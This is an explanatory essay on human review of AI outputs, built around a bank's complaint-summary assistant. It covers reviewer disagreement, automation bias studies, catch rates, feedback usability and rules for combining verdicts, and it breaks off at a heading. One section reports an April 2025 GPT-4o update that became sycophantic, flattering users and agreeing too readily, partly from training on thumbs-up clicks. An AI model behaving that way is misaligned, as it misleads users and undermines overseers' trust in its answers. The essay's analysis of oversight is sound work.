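Researchers who study data labelling have argued for keeping a record of labellers' disagreements. Aroyo and Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), argue that disagreement can reflect ambiguity and real differences of interpretation. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), add that a majority vote can erase important differences between labellers. If the bank's handlers split on a third of complaints that mention gambling, that suggests the redress policy doesn't deal with gambling properly. A bank that kept only the majority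 verdict would miss this.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The bank can learn from the split that its policy has a gap and still owe both customers the same treatment. Disagreement is then information for whoever writes the policy and an error from the customers' point of view. The real conflict is over whether more care would lead reviewers to one right answer, and the bank can look for evidence on that in each case:

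- If reviewers reverse their own verdicts about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is error.
- If they agree once they have the same file or a clearer question, the disagreement was information about the review process and not about their values.
- If their verdicts stay the same and their stated rules predict what they will decide on new cases, they probably hold different standards.
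- If a record, a law or a regulator's rule answers the question, someone is wrong, however sincere the disagreement.

A standard can be stable and well argued but still mistaken. The lawyer, for example, might consistently reject summaries because of a phrase that no court would treat as an admission.

An agreement score alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose the 12 disputes between the handler and the officer all came from lapses of attention. Most would disappear if the two reviewed the cases again. Suppose instead that the five summaries only the officer rejected all omitted a sign of financial difficulty, and the seven only the handler rejected all omitted an earlier payment. Both reviewers would repeat their verdicts and could explain them. Kappa is 0.27 in both situations because the counts are the same.

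If the bank repeats the review, it should mix the 12 disputed summaries with some that both reviewers accepted. Otherwise the reviewers will know that every case is disputed, and the bank will never find the mistakes they both made.

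## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Two reviewers can agree about a summary and both be wrong, so the bank can't tell from agreement figures how many faulty summaries get through. To find out, somebody has to establish which summaries are wrong and compare the reviewers' verdicts with those findings.

### 1,000 summaries, 50 of them wrong

Suppose a full check against the letters shows that 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a handler who reviewed them all caught 60% of the wrong ones and rejected 4% of the correct ones.

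| | Summary is wrong | Summary is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler rejects | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Handler accepts | 20 | 912 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

She missed 20 wrong summaries and rejected 38 correct ones. Her review more than halved the error rate, from 5% of all summaries to about 2.1% (20 of 932) of those she accepted. But only 30 of her 68 rejections (44%) were justified, so a product manager who looked only at the rejections might conclude that she is bad at the job.

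Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not enough to judge how well a reviewer catches mistakes. The handler's accuracy is (30 + 912)/1,000, or 94.2%. A colleague who accepts every summary without opening the letter scores 95%. A more suspicious colleague, who catches 90% of the wrong summaries and wrongly rejects 6% of the right ones, has the lowest accuracy of the three.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
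|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95.0% | 50 | 0 |
| Handler | 94.2% | 20 | 38 |
| More suspicious colleague | 93.8% | 5 | 57 |

Correct summaries outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so accuracy mostly reflects how a reviewer treats the correct ones. Accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. At the bank, a false alarm might lead to ten minutes of rereading, while a miss might mean a customer loses her compensation. Leaving aside the time it takes, the handler's review is worth having if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm (38/30).

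The bank also has to rewrite the 68 rejected summaries, and a tired handler could introduce an error into one of the 38 that were correct.

### Why reviewers follow a wrong output

The 60% figure is invented. Real catch rates depend partly on automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A handler makes a commission error if she reads about the lost job and still approves a plain refund of charges. She makes an omission error if she never looks for a phone call because the summary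 doesn't mention one.

One explanation, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), is that people skip independent checks because they have to divide their attention, and that they skip them most when their mental workload is high. If so, a reviewer with thirty cases left at four in the afternoon would be likely to review them poorly.

Survey researchers have a related account of how people check codes that someone else has assigned to survey answers. In this account, checkers save mental effort by using shortcuts such as first impressions, go easier on sources they like or trust, and expect a system's output to follow some logic even when an error is random.

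Fluent language may add to the problem, because a well-written summary sounds as if its author had read the letter. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### An experiment with 2,784 people

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several of these ideas on online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether the value stated above each table, "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, imitating errors language models had made on the same task.

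The researchers randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. Some saw three correct values at the start and others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. They scored only the last seven tables, in which four values were wrong and three were right.

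Participants who had to type in a correction rejected fewer values. They missed more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but did not differ in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject anything, without making them worse at telling correct values from wrong ones. If a bank required a written reason for every change of category, its handlers might let more wrong categories through, and the bank would not notice if it looked only at accuracy.

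A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more wrong values and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference, but it remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The result is still a reason for the bank not to staff its review entirely with volunteers who are excited about the assistant.

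Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a meaningful difference. The second result is evidence against the idea that reviewers form a lasting impression early on, at least within ten tables.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

- They caught 82% of values with a wrong digit or similar slip.
- They caught about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
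- They caught 31% of values that broke the definitions printed on the screen.

The bank's reviewers might similarly find a mistyped fee much more easily than a misapplied redress policy. The experiment included nothing like the missing phone call, because every error was a value participants could see and check against the table.

An accuracy of 66% is also less impressive than it sounds, since rejecting all seven values would have scored 57%. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can show what changed people's tendency to reject a value, but not how many misses were due to seeing a suggestion rather than to the difficulty of the task.

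### Physicians who saw wrong advice

Trials with professionals are smaller but closer to the bank's situation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

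Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and it was 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

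These averages cover all six patients. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. However, the comparison group received correct advice on the same patients, so part of the gap may come from physicians lacking good help rather than being misled by wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the two effects. The age of the model matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a remedy on 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1.

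Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a design that avoids this difficulty. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA, along with the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors.

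Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Readers can also work out from the published counts what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
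| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA's assistance was clearly worthwhile overall, but when CORA was wrong, seeing its answer reduced physicians' accuracy from about 50% to 34%. The 34% is the study's closest measure of a catch rate, though it probably understates how often physicians noticed a problem, because someone can distrust CORA's answer without knowing the right one.

Physicians also judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure might have been more likely to see support. But a review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness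 of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

This matters for the bank if its assistant shows a quotation from the letter beside each sentence of the summary, because the quotations can all be genuine, and the groundedness score good, even when the summary omits something.

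Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by a different number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI support, or about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Calculated the same way, the rate in the dermatology study would be 17 out of 736, or about 2%, although physicians there gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

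The tissue study also tested time pressure. The rate stayed at about 7%, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. This only partly supports the idea that a heavier load makes people follow advice more often.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Review seems to help, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

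| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. The very experienced radiologists caught far more of the wrong suggestions than the others did, but still made mistakes on more than half of those cases. A bank that tested its reviewers only on correct outputs would therefore not learn which of them could spot a wrong one.

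Other studies find a similar but smaller pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and medical students on diagnosing ear infections. It used an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index fell from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of experience.

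The wider evidence is mixed. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Two reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Ten examined how expertise affected clinicians' actions. Five of those found that experts agreed with the AI less often in general, which helps only when the AI is wrong, and the other five found no clear relationship.

"Expertise" also covers several things, which may not protect equally against AI mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan were qualified doctors with recent training in AI, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Knowing the subject probably helps most when only a specialist can recognise the error. Beck and colleagues' online workers caught few errors that required an understanding of emissions rules, and an accountant who works with those rules would surely have done better. An experienced handler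 likewise knows why a lost job matters, but that knowledge doesn't help if she never reads the second page.

### Reviewers also reject sound outputs

People sometimes reject an output because an AI produced it or because they prefer their own judgement, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who does this looks vigilant because she is visibly changing the AI's outputs.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. Those whom the experiment made more concerned about their image followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. A handler might likewise rewrite a good summary if she thinks her manager sees unchanged summaries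 as a sign of laziness.

Professionals also reject correct AI suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus with AI support. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis, while in 8% a correct suggestion led them to correct a wrong diagnosis. Experts were also more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI's suggestion was correct, which is hard to explain by stubbornness alone. The ear-infection study found the opposite effect of experience. Its most experienced physicians were the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis, so senior reviewers are not always the ones who resist good advice.

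The best workplace evidence comes from a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model built into the patient record. The model commented automatically as officers wrote their notes, and they could ignore its comments.

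An expert panel later reviewed 1,000 outputs that had come with a red alert, the most serious kind. It rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Undue rejection therefore seems to have been the bigger problem in these clinics, at least for serious alerts. But outright rejection accounts for only part of the 71.6%. Clinicians ignored the advice in 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so even if the panel faulted all of those decisions, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified ones involved following it in part. The panel also judged from records, and a clinician seeing the patient may have known something that wasn't in the notes or may not have had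 the recommended test available.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI support and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment, although the clinicians' notes did improve. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians' uneven use of the system may have weakened any effect on patients. If so, false alarms do a kind of harm that the bank's example leaves out, because the organisation loses the benefit of good outputs that reviewers reject.

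### More outputs, and more complicated ones

Reviewers who catch 60% of errors at one volume may catch a smaller share when the volume doubles. If the bank gives a handler twice as many summaries in the same hours, she has half as long for each. Even if her catch rate stayed the same, twice as many errors would get through.

He et al. (July 2026) followed 802 software developers whose output of code changes rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The share of proposed changes that teams accepted into their shared code (the merge rate) stayed flat, as did the share of accepted changes that teams later undid (the revert rate).

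This is mildly reassuring, because if quality had obviously collapsed, teams would probably have rejected or reverted a much larger share of changes. But flat rates at double the volume still mean about twice as many reverted changes, and they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the code.

To see why, suppose that 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault, and reviewers reject eight of them and none of the sound changes. The merge rate is 92% and two faulty changes get through. Now suppose that 16 of every 100 contain a fault and hurried reviewers again reject only eight of them. The merge rate is still 92%, but the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50% and eight faulty changes get through. With 2.09 times as many changes, about 17 faulty ones get through, up from two.

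The revert rate is not a reliable measure of how many mistakes reviewers miss, because it counts only faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to fix by undoing it. Developers can also repair a fault with a further change, which leaves no revert, and a security weakness may sit in the code for a year before anyone finds it. The flat rates could also have a good explanation, such as better code and reviewers who are as careful as before. The bank would face the same uncertainty if its handlers went on changing 7% of the assistant's categories after their caseload doubled.

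Complexity changes what people check as well as how long checking takes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents, AI systems that plan a task, use tools and change code themselves. A person overseeing an agent has to judge its actions as well as its final output. To do this, the developers set limits before starting, planned the work with the agent, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the result afterwards.

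The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests saves a great deal of reading, but tests check only what their writers thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. They conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect.

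Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were regular users of agents. The interviews show how such people say they work, but did not measure how many errors they catch. They suggest that much of the useful control can happen before there is anything to review. The bank's handler has only the last of the four opportunities, since she sees the summary once it is finished. She may also develop her own version of the passing test, such as checking that the fees in the summary add up and trusting the rest.

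### Laboratory tests and workplace review

Most of the catch rates above come from tasks in which the researchers knew the right answers and the reviewers knew they were in a study. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings.

Errors in these studies were also far more common than the bank would tolerate. Four of the seven scored values in the emissions experiment were wrong, as were half the recommendations given to one group in Pakistan and 12 of the 40 later mammogram suggestions. Someone who often sees errors may become more watchful than a handler who sees one wrong summary in twenty. If so, laboratory studies overestimate how often reviewers catch errors.

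Other differences work in the opposite direction. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. In all four, domain experts did tasks from their own work. Among the nine, the evidence was weaker where experts did the same. Many of the other studies relied on online workers with no stake in the task. Real reviewers, who may have to answer for their decisions, might therefore take more care than people paid a small fee to take part. Nobody knows which effect is generally larger.

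A workplace could measure its own catch rate, but it rarely has the records to do so. The bank's log shows an acceptance whether the handler missed an error or was right to accept the summary, so the bank can count her 68 rejections but not her 20 misses.

Checking a sample of accepted summaries gives only a rough estimate of the handler's catch rate. Suppose the compliance officer draws 100 of the 932 and finds two that are wrong. The true error rate among all 932 could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%, which means between 2 and 66 misses. Since the handler caught 30 errors, the handler's catch rate could be as high as 93% or as low as 31%. These figures assume that the officer finds every error in her sample.

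Larger samples narrow the range of uncertainty slowly because errors are rare. The panel in Kenya found 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs among the 1,000 it reviewed. If clinicians had resisted 60% of those 42, that figure would still be uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

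## Can developers use the feedback that reviewers give?

When a handler notices the missing phone call and corrects the category, she protects that customer, but later customers are safer only if a developer can use her feedback to change the assistant.

Feedback is most useful if it passes four tests:

- It is correct. The summary really does omit something material.
- It is specific. It points to the phone call and not to the summary as a whole.
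- It identifies the kind of fault, here an omission, so that developers can count similar cases.
- It leads to a change that someone can check, for example by running the new version on 200 letters that mention an earlier call and counting the omissions.

A handler can pass the first three tests on her own. The fourth depends mostly on the developers and on what records the bank keeps.

### Five kinds of feedback on one summary

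Suppose the handler is reviewing the summary that covers the overdraft fees but omits the customer's call about losing her job. The bank could collect the handler's opinion in several ways.

| Feedback | What the handler enters | What a developer learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One click | She disliked something | Whether the problem was the summary, the category or a slow screen |
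| Score from 1 to 5 | 2 | Roughly how bad she thinks it is | Which fault she saw, and whether a colleague's 2 means the same |
| Pairwise preference | Prefers another version, which mentions the call | Which version is better | Why, and whether either is good enough to use |
| Labelled error | "Omission: call about lost job, page 2" | The kind of fault and where to look | What caused it |
| Corrected output | Adds a sentence about the call and changes the category | What she would have accepted | Which edits were necessary and which were a matter of taste |

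A preference between two versions is quick to give, and it avoids the problem that some reviewers score more strictly than others. But if both versions omit the call, the reviewer will probably choose the better-written one, and the developer won't learn about the omission from her choice.

A corrected output contains the most information, but it can still be hard to interpret. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors changed only 34 of 144 AI-written answers to patients. Their edits typically shortened the answers, from an average of 356 characters to 264. A developer could reasonably conclude that the doctors wanted shorter answers, but couldn't tell whether a deleted sentence was wrong or merely unnecessary. Labelling each correction would help, but it would take the reviewer longer.

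Thumbs-down clicks don't show what went wrong, but they can lead to repairs if somebody investigates them. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a case at NVIDIA, whose NVInfo chatbot received 495 thumbs-down clicks. The developers traced 26 to routing, the step that sends a question to the right specialist part of the system. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada had gone to the part for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. They estimated by extrapolation that about 16 more came from faulty rephrasing of the question. They put the other 453 (91.5%) in a category called "other". Some of those may have had causes that the developers recognised but did not list.

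### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had trouble turning judgements into improvements. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap".

One reason feedback can be hard to use is that it often describes an overall impression. A young Black woman who tried one team's training chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted this, but could not tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

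The other cause is that several parts of a system can produce the same fault. Suppose the bank's assistant begins with a retrieval step, in which software selects the passages of a long letter that seem relevant. It then sends those passages to the language model with a prompt, the written instructions for the task. The phone call could disappear in three ways:

- The retrieval step leaves out the second page.
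- The prompt asks only for the disputed charges.
- The model receives the right passage and a sensible prompt but omits the call anyway.

The summary looks the same in all three cases, so the handler would give the same thumbs-down, label and correction. More expertise in complaints would not help her tell them apart, because she sees only the finished summary. The developer needs a record of which passages the model received. If the second page is missing from that record, the retrieval step is at fault. If it is there, the developer can reword the prompt and run it several times, since the output may vary between runs; one practitioner described a model that worked "two times in five".

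An average score is even harder to trace to a cause. One practitioner gave the example of a system that scores 4.6 out of ten, which is hard to improve if nobody knows what lowered the score. Another asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product if the score were bad enough. The company had not decided what to do with a bad result, so better feedback would not have solved that problem.

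Some teams responded by rebuilding everything. Others released products with known faults, and one practitioner said that nobody would ever invest in fixing them.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three strategies. The first is to plan evaluation while designing the system, writing down how each component is most likely to fail, how the team would notice, and what it could adjust. The second is to keep a shared log of observations, discuss it regularly, and ask experts to explain why an output fails instead of only marking it wrong. The third is to make one change at a time and measure its effect before making the next.

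The study did not test these strategies, which come from related work and from what the more successful teams reported. They are sensible, but changing one thing at a time can mislead developers. If the retrieval step drops the second page and the prompt also asks only for charges, fixing either one alone leaves the call missing, so a developer who tests the fixes separately would conclude that neither works.

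Small tests can also miss a real improvement. If a new prompt cut the omission rate from 10% to 5%, the bank would need about 430 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It could usually manage with fewer if both versions summarised the same letters, but ten letters would still be too few.

### Do ratings reflect substance or style?

Developers who act on ratings can make a system worse if reviewers reward how an output sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing language models to answer either confidently or cautiously. Online workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked some of the answers themselves.

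| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by online workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The online workers marked the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

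The experiment also exposed a weakness in labelled errors. Workers marked an answer as factually wrong more often when it belonged to a different question, although an irrelevant answer can be true. Their poor opinion of the whole answer probably affected their other judgements. A handler who dislikes a clumsy summary might likewise report faults that it doesn't have.

These workers were not domain experts, and the models are now old. More recent studies of expert ratings have mixed results, and most look only at length. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* compared answers about when patients need a hip replacement. Each doubling in length multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16, or by about 10 after adjusting for the model. The experts may have been biased towards long answers, but longer answers may also cover more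 of what the medical guideline requires. GPT-4 received similar accuracy ratings to GPT-4o with about 20% fewer words, so length alone did not determine the ratings.

Clinicians rating advice on diabetes showed no such preference. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), length was not significantly associated with any of six qualities, including accuracy and clarity. At the top of the confidence interval, each 100 extra words would add about 0.2 points to the chatbot's overall quality score on a five-point scale. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, which appears to report the same study, gives average scores of 4.37 for the chatbot and 3.58 for clinicians. Even at 0.2 points per 100 words, length would explain that gap only if the chatbot's answers were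 several hundred words longer than the clinicians'.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators rated physicians' answers to questions about medicines above a chatbot's, although the physicians' answers were shorter (a median of 77 words, compared with 186). This suggests that the evaluators didn't simply prefer longer answers. However, they recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written, so some may have favoured their colleagues.

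Physicians can also distinguish a confident manner from accuracy, at least when they score the two separately. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), seven physicians gave one model, ERNIE Bot, high procedural scores for its direct, step-by-step answers, but rated its factual accuracy as poor where safety was at stake.

Style and substance are not always separate, though. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2025) reports that physicians objected to answers that listed advantages and disadvantages evenly when the patient needed to hear that an option was unsafe. The bank's assistant could make the same mistake by writing that the customer "contacted the bank about her circumstances", which is polite and true but leaves out the lost job.

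None of these expert studies varied the style while keeping the facts the same, so they can't show how much style alone sways an expert. The bank could test this with its own handlers by writing plain and polished versions of summaries that have a known omission, and giving each handler only one version of each summary.

### When users liked a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the reward signals in training. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI thinks that using these clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy, along with other parts of the update.

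Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But most of the company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it within days.

The testers were right, but their feedback was too vague to show what to change. OpenAI also had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It now says it will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. Vague feedback from an experienced reviewer can therefore be a good reason to stop and investigate, even if it doesn't yet show a developer what to fix.

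### Measured improvements at Airbnb

Researchers rarely measure a system before and after developers act on reviewers' feedback. Many of the studies of expert reviewers, such as the one with three psychiatrists, end once the reviewers have given and explained their verdicts.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a pilot at Airbnb. Forty customer support staff used an assistant that retrieved company documents and suggested replies. In more than 5,000 cases, they chose between two suggestions, recorded whether they used one and why, rated the retrieved documents, and reported any that were missing.

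This design avoids much of the results-actionability gap, because staff judged the documents separately from the reply. Developers used the judgements of documents to retrain the retrieval step, and the preferences and reasons to retrain the model that wrote the replies. The comparison included a version retrained on feedback collected outside live work.

| Measure (1 is best) | Before | Retrained on offline feedback | Retrained on live feedback |
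|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match between the model's and people's citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Every measure improved, but offline feedback alone produced roughly half of the gain or more on most of them. Live feedback may have a clearer advantage in speed, since it cut the time to update the models from three months to weeks.

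The tests used later examples from the same feedback programme, so they partly show that the system learned what these 40 people wanted. The helpfulness figures came from automated scoring. Staff adopted the new suggestions 4.5% more often, which is useful evidence from real work, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether customers' problems were solved more often.

Their results also show the danger of training on preferences alone, which raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the developers kept only preferred replies that staff had used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. At the bank, a developer could give more weight to a summary that a handler relied on than to one she only preferred.

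Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the reports of missing documents that staff made during a case, but with only 63.9% of those made afterwards. Timing made little difference to the other kinds of feedback. A handler should therefore report a missing call record while she has the file open, but she could leave the scores until later.

### Correcting the answers in a medical test

Expert corrections can also improve the test developers use to judge a system. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from written notes. For the reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts and computer scripts did the calculations.

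In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 answers in the test set, mostly using AI agents. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each answer without seeing the original, and the researchers generally accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed. This produced 887 new answers. In 286 cases, the new answer differed materially from the original or the agents found that an answer could not be calculated from the notes, which suggests that at least 27% of the test set was wrong.

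Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases, with one physician on each. Their answers matched the agents' in 37 cases and the originals in ten (20%). That 20% applies only to these disputed cases, not to the whole test. In the 13 cases where the physician and the agents disagreed, no second physician checked who was right.

The researchers made good use of this small amount of expert time. When a physician's answer exposed a systematic mistake by the agents, the researchers also corrected similar cases that no physician had seen. The bank could do the same if a handler's correction showed that the assistant always misread one type of fee.

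Ye and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers caused the original test to understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

They also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and the other on the agents' new answers. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points, or about seven cases. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 recalculated answers, where the agents' answers served as the standard, and only about one point on other medical tests. Because the training answers came from the agents, the experiment measures the benefit of better answers, not the direct effect of physicians' corrections.

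A test with corrected answers may still measure the wrong thing. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found errors in the benchmark too, but its main objection is that the test mostly measures whether a model can remember formulas and do precise arithmetic. Doctors look these formulas up. Ye and colleagues partly avoided the problem by letting the leading models search the web and run code. Similarly, if the bank's handlers corrected every redress category in a set of old complaints, developers would have a better test of the categories, but it would not show whether the summaries left out phone calls.

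## How can conflicting reviews be turned into one decision?

Developers can correct a test answer only once the bank has decided what the right answer is, and a customer needs one letter even if the reviewers disagree about her case. For example, they disagree about the summary that covers the overdraft fees but omits the phone call about the lost job. On a ten-point scale with a pass mark of 6, the complaints handler, the product manager and the lawyer accept it with scores of 8, 9 and 8. The compliance officer rejects it with a 2 because the call is a sign of financial difficulty.

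| Rule | What happens to this summary | What the rule assumes | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appointed expert decides | Accepted if the handler decides, rejected if the officer does | One person can recognise every fault that matters | Her blind spots become the bank's standard |
| Majority vote | Accepted, three to one | Most reviewers can recognise this kind of fault | A fault that only one reviewer recognises gets through |
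| Average score | Accepted, with 6.75 | Strengths can make up for weaknesses | Clear writing outweighs a missing fact |
| Adjudication by a fifth person | Probably rejected, if she reads the whole letter | She knows more than the reviewers, or looks harder | She never sees the faults that everyone missed |
| Discussion to consensus | Probably rejected, once the officer points to page two | People change their minds because of evidence | They give in to seniority, or want to go home |
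| Veto for a named risk | Rejected | The bank has listed the right risks | Nobody can overrule a false alarm |

This summary is faulty, which makes the rules that reject it look better than they are. If the officer had objected only to the word order, the majority would have been right.

### One expert with the final word

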